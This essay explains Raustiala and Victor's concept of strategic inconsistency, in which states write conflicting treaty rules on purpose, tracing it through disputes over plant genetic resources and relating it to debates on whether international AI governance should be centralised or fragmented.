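# Strategic inconsistency: Raustiala and Victor's idea and the debate over fragmented AI governance

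## What strategic inconsistency is and how it is supposed to work

Strategic inconsistency, a term from international relations, is the practice of writing a rule in one international institution so that it conflicts with a rule in another, to force a change in the second. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) for an occasional tactic in the long dispute over who owns seeds, plants and their genes. Scholars know the article mainly for another term, "regime complex", which describes the setting that makes the tactic possible. Strategic inconsistency also bears on whether states should govern artificial intelligence through one international institution or many, a question Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp took up in 2020.

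### Regimes and regime complexes

Raustiala and Victor objected to how most scholars in their field studied international cooperation. These scholars took one treaty, usually with one organisation to run it, and explained its content by the power, interests and ideas of the states that negotiated it. They assumed, mostly without saying so, that negotiators begin with a clean slate, with either no earlier rules on the subject or only rules that are easy to discard.

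The assumption fits some cases. The diplomats who wrote the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced no earlier rules on those chemicals, so they could turn their political bargain directly into precise rules with a timetable. They did worry that the treaty's trade sanctions might breach world trade law, so they drafted the sanctions narrowly. But Raustiala and Victor expected such cases to become rarer as institutions multiplied. In *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Raustiala (2018) cite a 2003 count of more than 2,400 intergovernmental organisations, including subsidiary bodies, and put the number of international agreements in the hundreds of thousands.

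In this literature, a regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states share on one subject, usually with a treaty or an organisation at its core. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping regimes on one subject, none of which ranks above the others. Each regime in the complex is called an elemental regime. Elemental regimes have separate forums and often separate members. Even when the members are nearly the same, a government may send its trade ministry to one forum and its environment ministry to another, and can end up agreeing to two inconsistent rules.

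Such a clash is hard to end because neither rule ranks above the other. Inside a country, a court, a legislature or, in the last resort, an election can settle which of two rules prevails. International law has no general equivalent. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement may carry far more political weight than an environmental convention, yet the two are legally equal.

Lawyers have some rules of thumb for conflicts between treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later treaty generally supersedes an earlier one, and under *lex specialis* a specialised agreement prevails over a general one. These rules can conflict when the older treaty is the more specialised. In his 2007 commentary *Density and Conflict in International Intellectual Property Law*, Raustiala wrote that it is often uncertain how these doctrines apply, and that diplomats rather than judges resolve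 many of the conflicts. Zapatero (2025), in *The unattainable logic of treaty antinomy*, lists further gaps: the rules depend on distinctions of subject matter, do not reach third parties, and offer no formal way to annul a conflicting provision. Some institutions claim supremacy. The United Nations Charter has a supremacy clause, and the Court of Justice of the European Union insists that European law and human rights obligations take priority. Alter and Raustiala point out that comparing such claims is enough to show that states can contest them.

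### The four conjectures

Raustiala and Victor put forward four conjectures about regime complexes, not a full theory, and explored them through the history of the plant treaties.

Earlier rules constrain later ones, an effect social scientists call path dependence. Before negotiations begin, governments and industries have already arranged their interests and expectations around existing rules, even when those rules contradict one another, so the resulting text does not simply reflect the current balance of power. Raustiala and Victor found this effect in particular rules, though the rules on plant genetic resources as a whole changed radically over several decades.

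They also expected forum shopping, in which actors choose the institution most likely to give the result they want. The amount of forum shopping should depend on how hard a forum is to enter, who belongs to it, and which other issues negotiators can link to the one they are discussing. For example, a state with a large market does well in a forum where it can trade access to that market for the rule it wants.

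Raustiala and Victor's most important conjecture for strategic inconsistency is that conflicts will appear at the "joints" between elemental regimes, because no single negotiation covers the whole subject. Talks run on different timetables, and domestic agencies with their own agendas have taken over much of the work that foreign ministries once did. Conflicts can arise without anyone wanting them. Most negotiators try to prevent them, and one of their devices is the savings clause, a treaty provision meant to keep the treaty from overriding, or conflicting with, another one. Lawyers disagree about whether such clauses work. Raustiala wrote in 2007 that in practice they often "simply sow confusion or defer conflict".

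The remaining conjecture is that states settle inconsistencies through implementation before they renegotiate. They adopt broad rules that each side can read in its own way, try out solutions in practice, and later write the successful ones into law. If a conflict persists, they first look for an interpretation that removes it. They negotiate a new treaty only as a last resort, because reopening one agreement tends to reopen others. Delay can also help, since interests may shift in the meantime and end the conflict.

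### How a deliberate conflict works

The conflict described so far is unplanned. Raustiala and Victor write very little about deliberate conflict in their article, which runs from page 277 to page 309. The term "strategic inconsistency" first appears on page 298, in a parenthesis about something they had observed "in a few cases". They explain it in a paragraph across pages 301 and 302, predict on page 305 that campaigners for traditional knowledge would try it, and mention it again in one sentence on page 306. The abstract does not mention it. Raustiala gave it a similarly small place in 2007. He wrote that rules from different forums are in many cases broadly compatible, because the same political interests shape them, because international rules are often vague, and because government lawyers worry about contradictions.

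A coalition of states uses strategic inconsistency when it dislikes a rule but cannot change it in the forum where it was made. It moves to another forum, where the member states or the ministries represented suit it better, and deliberately secures a rule that contradicts the first. No court or hierarchy settles which rule prevails, so the status of the old one becomes uncertain. Diplomats who work with law feel pressure to treat like cases alike, and they regard a glaring contradiction as a problem to solve. The contradiction therefore goes on the agenda, and the old rule's defenders end up discussing a matter they had considered closed.

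In Raustiala and Victor's account, a contradiction only sets the agenda for later efforts, which typically try to make the rules consistent again, and nothing guarantees that they will do so on the coalition's terms. Raustiala was more cautious still, writing that the new rule may create uncertainty about the old one and "perhaps" lead to its renegotiation or to a court case. The mechanism also requires two conditions that are in tension. International law must be weak enough that nobody can simply rule on the conflict, but states must take the law seriously enough that they cannot ignore the conflict.

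### A numerical illustration

An invented example shows when the tactic should succeed. Suppose a trade treaty requires its members to grant long patents on medicines. The poorer members have asked for exceptions without success, so they go to a health organisation where they hold a majority and pass a treaty that lets any state copy medicines in an emergency.

The states that like the patent rule can now either concede an emergency exception in the trade treaty, and lose 3, or ignore the clash and live with the legal uncertainty, as drug companies lose confidence in their patents and lawyers argue over each case. If they would lose 4 from the uncertainty, they concede, because that is the smaller loss. If they would lose only 2, they ignore the clash and the trade treaty stays as it was.

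So a contradiction is not enough. It has to cost the defenders of the old rule more than the concession would:

cost of legal uncertainty > cost of the concession

The coalition can change either side of this inequality. It can raise the cost of uncertainty by persuading more states to act on the new rule, or it can ask for a smaller concession. Even if uncertainty costs the defenders only 2, they would accept a concession that costs 1. The defenders can try to reduce the uncertainty. If they get a savings clause into the health treaty, and it convinces most lawyers that the patents stand, the cost of uncertainty may fall from 4 to 2, leaving them no reason to concede. A court with authority over both treaties would remove most of the uncertainty, whichever way it ruled. Defenders who see an even chance that states will never use the health treaty face an expected cost of 2, not 4, so they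 should wait.

The example leaves out how the tactic harms the coalition that uses it. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* (Faude and Parizek, 2020) makes that harm central to a formal model of dissatisfied states that set up a rival institution, or shift their efforts to another existing one, after reform talks stall. The model has two blocs, a defender and a challenger. Each prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal point, and the challenger also takes a fixed loss from the new arrangement. Unless the old arrangement was extremely lopsided, rival rules at first leave both blocs worse off.

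Faude and Parizek argue that a challenger creates rival rules to show defenders how serious it is. Defenders discount complaints because they are easy to make. Creating rival rules takes much more effort, so it shows that the challenger means what it says. The stalled talks can then restart on different terms, and the two blocs may bring their rules together through small concessions.

The model treats each bloc as a single actor and gives both equal power, but Faude and Parizek think a challenger is much more likely to succeed if it includes a major power. That condition is demanding, and the countries that tried the tactic in the plant dispute were developing ones. Faude and Parizek also count a weaker sense of legal obligation among the harms of rival rules, a point they take from the political scientist Daniel Drezner. If that is right, frequent use of the tactic would reduce the respect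 for consistency that it depends on.

### Forum shopping, regime shifting and accident

Forum shopping need not produce contradictory rules. For example, a government is forum shopping when it invites the election monitors most likely to approve its election, but it writes no rule. A coalition that uses strategic inconsistency also has to find a friendly forum, but it goes there to create a rule that will conflict with rules made elsewhere.

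Regime shifting is broader than strategic inconsistency. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer used the term in 2004 for attempts to change the status quo by moving treaty talks, lawmaking or standard-setting from one venue to another, and he returned to it in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (2009). His main case was how developing countries responded to TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. After losing in the WTO, they encouraged bodies such as the World Health Organization to issue statements on the balance between patents and public health, then cited those statements in the WTO to negotiate exceptions. Such a campaign may include a contrary rule, but it may also rely only on declarations and reinterpretations that contradict no existing rule.

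Accidental conflict is harder to distinguish from strategic inconsistency, because both can produce exactly the same texts. The difference is what the drafters intended, and outsiders need evidence of that beyond the conflict itself. A review on Völkerrechtsblog, a site on international law, notes that the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, presumed that treaty conflicts would be rare and rarely intentional. The book under review, Ranganathan's *Strategically Created Treaty Conflicts and the Politics of International Law*, disputes this, arguing that in several instances states created treaty conflicts on purpose to bring about change in multilateral regimes. Several instances are enough to show that the tactic exists, but not that it is common.

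Two rules can also differ without conflicting. Many bilateral agreements require stronger patent protection than TRIPS does, but a state that obeys the stricter agreement also obeys TRIPS. Raustiala considered whether these agreements were strategic inconsistency in the opposite direction and decided that they were not, because the negotiators of TRIPS had expressly made it a minimum standard.

### Later use of the idea

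Alter and Meunier (2009), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, extended strategic inconsistency beyond the plant case. They compared overlapping institutions to a set of chessboards on which a move in one game repositions the pieces in others, and named three strategies for this "chessboard politics": forum shopping, regime shifting and strategic inconsistency. They also noted a related idea, strategic ambiguity, in the rivalry between Britain and France over whether NATO or the European Union should lead on European security. The two countries' repeated clashes left both institutions' policies vaguer than policymakers had intended.

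Alter and Meunier changed the purpose of the tactic slightly. They first describe the aim as undermining a rule in another agreement, which is close to Raustiala and Victor's original idea. In their summary, however, states create a contradictory rule to give themselves more freedom to choose which rule to follow. On that reading, the tactic can succeed without any renegotiation, because a state that wants this freedom is content for the contradiction to last.

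Raustiala and Victor expected that after a clash, the pressure for consistency would push states towards a settlement. Alter and Meunier expected this only where states want similar things. Where preferences diverge, they expected some states to block every attempt to clarify the rules, so that the ambiguity persists. States create conflicts deliberately when their preferences diverge, so Alter and Meunier's expectation is more relevant to strategic inconsistency. It also implies that a coalition that needs the old rule rewritten is less likely to succeed.

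By 2018 the concept of the regime complex was common, but strategic inconsistency was still marginal. Alter and Raustiala explain the growth of regime complexes mainly by undirected pressures: the number of agreements, the fact that institutions are easier to add than to dismantle, shifts of power between states, and new problems that fit no existing mandate. They accept that choice also plays a part, and mention strategic inconsistency once, as something states may engage in deliberately. Their discussion of how states manoeuvre within a regime complex covers forum shopping, regime shifting and the creation of rival institutions, but not strategic inconsistency.

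## Plant genetic resources: the case behind the idea

Raustiala and Victor took both their examples of strategic inconsistency from the dispute over plant genetic resources. They distinguished "raw" resources, as found in nature, from "worked" ones, which breeders or laboratories have improved. A wild flower with an undiscovered medicinal gene is raw, and a drug developed from it is worked. The line is harder to draw in farming because farmers have improved many traditional crops over centuries without a formal breeding programme.

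### From common heritage to property

For most of history, anyone could take seeds or cuttings from another country and grow them. A farmer could own a particular plant, but nobody owned its genes. This arrangement later became known as the "common heritage of mankind".

Raustiala and Victor explain its decline with the economist Harold Demsetz's argument that people demand property rights in a resource once it becomes valuable enough to justify the trouble. Commercial seed breeding emerged in the 1920s, and in 1930 the United States began to grant patents on plants that reproduce asexually, such as fruit trees grown from cuttings. Genetic engineering raised the potential value of plants much further in the 1970s. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, and American companies began to seek similar protection abroad. By the end of the 1990s most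 governments treated raw genetic resources as the property of the state where they grow, much like oil or timber, and let companies hold intellectual property rights in modified ones.

No single negotiation produced this change. Raustiala and Victor count five elemental regimes, and different people dominated each of them.

| Elemental regime | Main rules on plants | Who dominated it |
|---|---|---|
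| UPOV, the convention on new plant varieties (1961, revised in 1978 and 1991) | Members must recognise plant breeders' rights | Plant breeders |
| The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | A non-binding Undertaking in 1983, and later a binding treaty | Agriculture ministries |
| CGIAR, an international network of crop research centres | Gene banks open to all | The research centres |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | States control access to their genetic resources, and users share the benefits | Environment ministries |
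| TRIPS, in the WTO (1994) | Members must protect plant varieties by patents or another effective system | Trade negotiators and intellectual property lawyers |

Plant breeders' rights are weaker than patents. They stop competitors from copying a new variety but let them use it to breed other varieties.

### The Undertaking of 1983

Under the old arrangement, developing countries received little for the genetic samples that others collected on their territory. UPOV and similar rules then obliged them to pay for improved varieties that breeders had developed partly from those samples. A coalition of developing countries, mainly from Latin America, took this complaint to the FAO with the support of a few industrialised countries. Any state could join the FAO, and developing countries dominated it.

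The result was the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources, which rested on the "universally accepted principle that plant genetic resources are a heritage of mankind". The principle covered worked resources as well as raw ones, so a company's new wheat variety was supposed to be as freely available as a wild grass. However, UPOV's members had recognised breeders' rights in such varieties since 1961.

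This contradiction was very likely deliberate. Raustiala and Victor call the Undertaking a counteroffensive against the spread of property rights, and anyone extending common heritage to worked resources would have noticed that breeders already claimed them. The coalition's further purpose is less certain. It may have wanted UPOV's members to renegotiate, or mainly to state a principle. Many developing countries were then campaigning for a New International Economic Order, a programme to redistribute wealth through new international institutions, and a declaration on seeds would have served that campaign even if UPOV never changed. Raustiala and Victor describe the aim as refocusing the agenda, but they support this with no quotes from delegates or citations of the negotiating record.

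The industrialised countries gave up very little. They went on collecting raw material under the principle of open access but refused to open their own worked material on the same terms, and eight of them entered formal reservations. The Undertaking was not binding, so breeders had little reason to fear for their rights, which survived it. UPOV's members revised their convention in 1991, but Raustiala and Victor do not connect that revision with the Undertaking.

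The pressure for consistency changed the newer text. In 1989 the FAO's members added an annex with an "agreed interpretation" that hid the disagreement without resolving it, and most of the reluctant countries then joined. The United States, Canada and Japan stayed out. In a second annex in 1991, the members affirmed that "nations have sovereign rights over their plant genetic resources". This reversed the 1983 position, as the developing countries themselves wanted.

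Developing countries had changed their minds about what their plants were worth. In the late 1980s, many of them saw campaigns in rich countries to save tropical forests as an intrusion, and responded by asserting sovereignty over the forests. Environmentalists argued that owners would protect forests if they could profit from them. In 1991 the American drug company Merck paid for the right to search for useful compounds in Costa Rica's rainforest, and other tropical governments hoped for similar contracts. Later economic studies suggested that these hopes were much too high, but by then the coalition behind the Undertaking had dropped its own rule, eight years after writing it.

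The Undertaking may later have given developing countries some of their freedom under TRIPS. When TRIPS negotiators discussed plants in the late 1980s, they could not agree on a single form of protection, so they let each state choose between patents and an "effective *sui generis* system", meaning one that it designs specially for plants. Raustiala and Victor attribute this vagueness partly to conflicts among existing rules, including the Undertaking. But UPOV's breeders' rights were already an established alternative to patents, and European law did not allow patents on plant varieties, so the Undertaking's own contribution is impossible to isolate.

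### The biodiversity convention and TRIPS

The second example began when the stronger side changed forums. American drug, entertainment and other companies wanted better protection for their intellectual property abroad. Developing countries argued that this issue belonged in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. The United States instead put it into the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the WTO. There it could offer access to its market in exchange for stricter rules, and states that wanted to join the WTO had to accept the whole package. The seed industry could not have achieved this alone, but its demands were bundled with those of more powerful industries. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, also came with an effective system for settling disputes.

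Developing countries made their own demands in the talks on the Convention on Biological Diversity. The talks, held under the UN Environment Programme, had started with conservation, a priority of many industrialised countries. The forum was easy to enter, and the subject was broad enough to cover almost anything. Raustiala and Victor compare the treaty to a Christmas tree on which governments and campaigners hung their ornaments. The convention, which states adopted at the Rio summit in 1992, obliges its parties to work towards sharing the benefits of genetic resources fairly with the states that provide them. Raustiala and Victor write that it "purposefully" included language that could be read as placing intellectual property below environmental protection and development, in apparent conflict with TRIPS.

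Raustiala and Victor cite no source for "purposefully" at that point. Elsewhere in the article they report that the US government and many American companies saw the language as an attempt to undermine TRIPS. That is evidence of how opponents understood the text, and opponents have reason to suspect the worst. The sequence of events is better evidence, because developing countries raised in the environmental talks what they had failed to get in the trade talks. But a state that loses in one forum and asks again in another may simply want the benefit, without wanting the two sets of rules to contradict each other or expecting the contradiction to reopen anything.

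The timing is also awkward, because the drafters of the convention were contradicting a draft. TRIPS was still under negotiation in 1992, and states adopted it only in 1994. The drafters may have hoped to influence the final text, which would make the convention a pre-emptive version of the tactic, but the TRIPS negotiators then had about two years to bring their agreement into line, and the two treaties still diverged. One could even accuse the TRIPS negotiators of the tactic, since they knew about the convention and wrote conflicting rules anyway, yet Raustiala and Victor do not describe TRIPS as strategic inconsistency.

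After 1994 the clash put a subject on the agenda, which Raustiala and Victor say is the first thing a deliberate conflict should do. The main proposal was a disclosure requirement, which would make patent applicants reveal where their genetic material came from so that the country of origin could claim its share. Jungcurt (2004), in *The politics of incoherence*, cites a WTO document listing more than 25 submissions on the subject to the council that oversees TRIPS. Delegates to the biodiversity convention debated it at every conference. But by 2004 the discussion had not led to such a rule in TRIPS.

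Jungcurt also describes how defenders of patents benefited from the conflict between the treaties. It gave many industrialised countries a legal reason to refuse to introduce a disclosure requirement, which they said would be incompatible with TRIPS. They still sought access to genetic resources in countries that had passed laws under the biodiversity convention. Raustiala and Victor make the related point that powerful states often found it convenient to let the convention serve as a "holding pen" for demands they wanted to keep out of the WTO.

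Developing countries did obtain a treaty that recognised their control over raw resources, which by 1992 mattered more to them than common heritage. Kennedy (2006), in *International Conflicts over Plant Genetic Resources*, regards the agreements as compromises rather than a series of victories for the industrialised countries. He finds states from both hemispheres on each side of the argument between property and open access. But developing countries won sovereignty because many environmentalists and biotechnology companies had come to favour it too. They made much less progress on benefit-sharing, where the treaty conflicted with what the industrialised countries wanted.

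### Ministries and deadlines

Raustiala and Victor's article also contains a rival, non-strategic explanation for the clash between the biodiversity convention and TRIPS. Environment ministries negotiated the convention and trade ministries negotiated TRIPS, so the same state could support benefit-sharing in one negotiation and strict patents in the other without anyone planning the contradiction.

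Deadlines made this worse. The environmental negotiators had to finish before the Rio summit, and the trade negotiators could not let a dispute about plants hold up an agreement that covered much of world trade. Both groups adopted broad wording and left the difficulties for later. The review of the TRIPS clause on plants, due after four years, had barely started by the end of 2003. Raustiala and Victor found that agreements reached under such deadlines tended to conflict with other regimes more than agreements from specialised forums did.

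This explanation suits the biodiversity convention better than the Undertaking. The FAO's talks on plants were narrow and under less pressure to reach agreement. Raustiala and Victor would expect states in such a forum to wait for a consensus, but in 1983 a majority pressed ahead despite eight objectors, which haste and vague drafting do not explain.

A mixture of the two explanations is also possible. An environment ministry might welcome a clash with the trade rules while the trade ministry of the same government tries to prevent it. The question of what "the state" intended then has no clear answer. Jungcurt makes a similar objection to theories that treat each state as one actor with stable preferences. Those theories imply that states that spend heavily on treaties should remove contradictions once they notice the problems they cause. He reviews three explanations for why states often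 do not: some states exploit the contradiction, the treaties rest on different principles, or removing the contradiction would upset a delicate bargain over who gets what. He argues that all three would be more convincing if scholars traced them to particular groups inside each country.

To establish intent, a historian would need instructions from capitals, early drafts, or records showing that delegates knew of the conflict and rejected wording that would have avoided it. Arguments over savings clauses are a promising place to look, since a state that wants a conflict should resist a clause that would prevent it. States bargained intensely over such a clause in the late 1990s, when they negotiated the biodiversity convention's protocol on trade in genetically engineered organisms. But resistance alone would prove little, because a state may oppose a savings clause simply to keep the new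 rules from being overridden.

### The gene banks

The dispute over CGIAR's gene banks was the one that most clearly ended in new law, but Raustiala and Victor do not attribute it to strategy. The gene banks hold large collections of crop samples, and for decades anyone could use them. Once developing countries claimed sovereignty over raw genetic resources, and the biodiversity convention confirmed the claim, open access was no longer consistent with the law.

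CGIAR first tried the easiest responses. It tried ignoring the convention, but that infuriated countries that wanted to control access. It also tried dividing its collections into samples from before 1992, which would stay open, and later ones, which would not. That proved expensive and hardly workable, because a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains, and nobody could say how much of its value came from each country or year. Breeders who worked with poor farmers also thought benefit-sharing was misguided for staple crops, because these crops earned little profit and the farmers needed more investment in them.

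After about a decade, states settled the matter in a new FAO treaty, the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources. Raustiala and Victor date it to 2002, but the FAO adopted it on 3 November 2001, according to AIPPI's *WIPO Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*, a survey by an association of patent and trademark specialists. The treaty places 35 food crops and 29 feed crops in a shared pool. Anyone who commercialises a product containing material from the pool must pay a share of the profits into a conservation fund, which is meant especially to help farmers and indigenous communities. The parties thus returned to a form of common heritage, but only for the listed crops and with a payment for commercial use.

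States on both sides had reason to settle the dispute over the gene banks. Property rights in staple crops were expensive to administer and brought little income, and slower breeding threatened food supplies in rich and poor countries alike. In the earlier disputes, in 1983 and 1992, the states that preferred strong patents could tolerate the contradiction.

### The forecast about traditional knowledge

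Patents reward a distinct invention by an identifiable person, so they fit poorly with what a community has learned about its plants over generations. Indigenous peoples feared that companies would patent this traditional knowledge and perhaps even charge them for the result. WIPO set up a committee on the subject in 2000. Raustiala and Victor ended their history by predicting that advocates of traditional knowledge would use new WIPO rules to create strategic inconsistency over who benefits from plant genetic resources, and so force states to resolve the conflict.

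The committee took more than two decades to produce a treaty. According to Mondaq's *WIPO Member States Approve New Treaty on Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge*, the effort began with a Colombian proposal in 1999. Opponents objected that new duties would burden patent applicants and that existing rules already dealt with the problem. WIPO's members adopted the treaty by consensus on 24 May 2024.

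Its central provision is the disclosure requirement that industrialised countries had resisted in the WTO. In the text that WIPO publishes, an applicant whose invention is based on genetic resources must name their country of origin or, if that is unknown, their source, such as a gene bank. An applicant whose invention is based on associated traditional knowledge must name the indigenous people or local community that provided it or, if that is unknown, its source. An applicant who has none of this information must declare that. An invention is "based on" a resource or knowledge only if the resource or knowledge was necessary for the invention, and the invention depends on the specific properties of the resource or on the knowledge.

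The disclosure duty is light. Parties may not require patent offices to check whether a disclosure is true. They must normally let applicants correct an omission, and they may not revoke a patent solely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless there was fraudulent intent. Xu (2026), in *The 2024 WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources*, considers the treaty a step in the right direction but finds it ambiguous about what triggers the duty, how far it extends and how states should enforce it.

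The treaty is a poor fit for the central point of the forecast. Raustiala and Victor had in mind conflicting rules on the allocation of benefits, and the treaty contains no rule on sharing profits. Its drafters also took care to avoid conflict. Parties must implement it in a "mutually supportive manner" with other relevant agreements, and a note to that article rules out reading the treaty to "derogate from or modify" another agreement. A coalition seeking a clash would try to keep out a savings clause of this kind.

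The forecast concerned what advocates would seek, however, and they may have demanded more than the compromise text contains. The drafting history gives only limited evidence of this. Inf'OGM, a news service on seeds and genetic engineering, reports that the first objective in an earlier draft was to ensure "mutual supportiveness" between agreements on genetic resources and those on intellectual property, which it reads as an attempt to reconcile the two. The phrase could also express a demand that patent law give way, but even then the advocates were openly seeking change within the patent system's own organisation rather than writing a contrary rule elsewhere.

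One part of the treaty does put pressure on a neighbouring agreement, the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which many inventors use to seek protection in several countries with one application. The parties to the 2024 treaty ask the Patent Cooperation Treaty's assembly to consider changing its rules so that applicants can disclose origins in the same filing. They could only ask because, as Infojustice notes, one treaty generally cannot control what another treaty's body does. In ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026), the law professor Chidi Oguamanam reports that the United States led opposition to even exploring an amendment. Industrialised countries, with the United States as their main voice, also insisted that WIPO's committee on traditional knowledge was the only forum for these questions, although they arise in other WIPO committees and UN agencies. The committee's current mandate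 allows it to discuss genetic resources but not to write new rules on them.

The treaty has not yet taken effect because it needs 15 ratifications or accessions. WIPO's (2026) final list of signatories has 44 names, most of them developing countries, with Australia and Switzerland among the few exceptions. Malawi ratified in December 2024 and Uganda in July 2025, Albania acceded in March 2026, and WIPO announced Peru's ratification on 8 July 2026, bringing the total to four. Oguamanam saw no strong interest among industrialised countries that month. In September, Brazil's ambassador to the WTO was still stressing the need for ratifications at an event that WHO (2026) describes.

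## One AI institution or many: the 2020 argument

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States vetoed the plan in the G7 the following year, and talks on a replacement moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Meanwhile, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the International Labour Organization and several standards bodies had started work on AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether so many separate bodies could govern the technology, or whether states needed a central organisation.

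They treated centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised because the WTO covers most of it, while hundreds of separate agreements govern the environment. They compared the record of older regimes on six points but did not design an AI organisation. Such an organisation might cover only high-risk uses, like autonomous weapons, or only the computing hardware that AI systems run on.

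### The six considerations

One argument for centralisation is that a central body has more political power to influence states and other organisations than scattered bodies do. Since the WTO was founded, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules, which Cihon and colleagues call a "chilling" effect. Environmental agreements have no comparable centre. When two of them overlap, neither has to defer to the UN Environment Programme, which has led to turf wars and contradictory policies.

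A central body is also cheaper to run and to take part in. Environmental treaties have multiplied so much that lawyers speak of "treaty congestion". Governments travel to many forums, report to many bodies and pay for secretariats that duplicate one another's work. This burden is hardest on poorer countries. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem in AI, where simultaneous meetings around the world strained civil society groups and each organisation had to find its own machine-learning experts.

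Their argument against centralisation was that central institutions are slow to create and can be brittle afterwards. It took 19 countries 8 months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach cuts of 38% among 125 parties. The comparison exaggerates the effect of size, since the Uruguay Round covered much more than tariffs. But the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

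An institution is brittle if it cannot adapt or if a single interest can capture it. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own procedures in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization of letting companies influence its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. A single AI body would give companies one obvious place to lobby. However, powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every forum in a fragmented system. Cihon and colleagues thought that good design, such as expiry dates for rules or regular renegotiation, could make a central body less brittle.

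Central bodies also face a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. With several institutions, a reluctant power can join some agreements and stay out of others. This matters for AI because the leading states have resisted international rules on related subjects such as cyberwarfare.

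Forum shopping can help or harm. The United States has led most of the successful moves between forums, including the transfer of intellectual property to the WTO, but weaker actors have used the tactic too. When talks on landmines stalled in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, campaigners and sympathetic states left that forum and secured a ban through the Ottawa Treaty. Campaigners against autonomous weapons were threatening to do the same. Cihon and colleagues thought such a move might speed up progress or produce a weak agreement that states did not implement.

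Policy coordination also depends on institutional design. A central body makes conflicting mandates less likely, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate on their own. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many smaller trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, though this took decades of forum shopping and inaction.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Because fragmentation would probably last for some time, they also concluded that someone should monitor whether the existing institutions were organising themselves or failing. They added that the real obstacle might be geopolitical, since states with a technological lead opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and would probably oppose it in a new institution too.

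### How much of the 2004 idea is there

Cihon and colleagues did not cite Raustiala and Victor or discuss strategic inconsistency. They took the term "regime complex" from a 2013 article by Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young, who use it for a network of three or more regimes on a common subject, with overlapping members and potentially problematic interactions. Cihon and colleagues came closest to strategic inconsistency when they listed forms of forum shopping, which include working across several organisations to make them compete. But organisations can compete for members, money or attention without adopting contradictory rules.

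*Fragmentation and the Future*, a journal version by the same three authors from the same year, applies the trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The abstract again covers forum shopping and policy coordination but does not mention deliberate rule conflict.

Maas returned to the subject in a 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. Rayón-Viña (2026) reports in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that Maas now argues a system of many centres is both the most realistic outcome and the more adaptable one. His framework for studying it has five steps: examine the origins and political viability of new regimes, map the existing institutions, track whether they are drifting apart or together, assess the consequences, and design ways to make the system work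 better. Rayón-Viña lists conflicts, gaps and cooperation as possible results of interaction between regimes, but does not mention states creating conflicts on purpose. Maas presents conflicts between institutions as something to manage in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*.

### Accidental and deliberate conflict

The 2020 paper's main example of contradictory policy was accidental. Since 1987 the Montreal Protocol has encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but HFCs are also potent greenhouse gases. A strategic explanation is implausible because there was no climate treaty to undermine in 1987. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992.

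States resolved the clash by adopting the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs. They did so in 2016, a year later than Cihon and colleagues state. No coalition had written the ozone rule to create a contradiction, and states could fix the clash by amending one treaty. Even so, the fix came 24 years after the climate convention, and the amendment has a long implementation period.

A deliberate clash would be harder to repair. Suppose the states with the leading AI companies agree in a small club not to export their most capable models. Poorer states then secure a UN treaty that gives every country a right to obtain such models for public health, and a few club members sign it. Better communication between the two secretariats would not resolve the contradiction, because the drafters of the UN treaty already know about it. It might help the club, whose members would learn of the plan early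 and could push for a savings clause.

A central body with authority over both agreements could settle the dispute, whereas liaison between equal institutions can only correct mistakes. Deliberate conflict therefore strengthens one argument for centralisation. But the poorer states would lose a source of leverage, and how much that mattered would depend on how the central body made decisions. If they held a majority of its votes, they could ask for access to the models directly. If the leading AI states held a veto, the poorer states would have given up their alternative forum for nothing. Cihon and colleagues note that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support and may simply have formalised existing power.

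The biodiversity convention's failure to change TRIPS is a reason not to overrate this leverage. The WTO's chilling effect also works against the tactic. Negotiators who want to avoid trouble leave out rules that might conflict with trade law, so pressure for consistency can favour the stronger institution before anyone has written a contrary rule. A powerful AI body could have a similar effect on smaller ones, even without formal authority over them.

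More recent research suggests that the motive behind a conflict affects how it ends. In *The complex effects of regime complexity*, Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn (2025) studied 77 disputes over which of several international norms or rules should prevail. Some disputes arise as side effects, when a new event calls for incompatible responses from different institutions. Since the parties don't necessarily want to undermine each other, the researchers expect states to handle these disputes cooperatively, which can bring the institutions closer together. They expect less cooperation and, eventually, more fragmentation when actors set one rule against another for political advantage.

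This agrees with Alter and Meunier's expectation that contradictions last where states want different things. But the 77 disputes fell into three groups, "benign", "malign" and "hybrid", so motives and outcomes do not always match.

Purposeful conflict is also a wider category than strategic inconsistency. It includes actors who exploit an existing overlap, as defenders of patents did with TRIPS, so a clash can start by accident and become strategic later.

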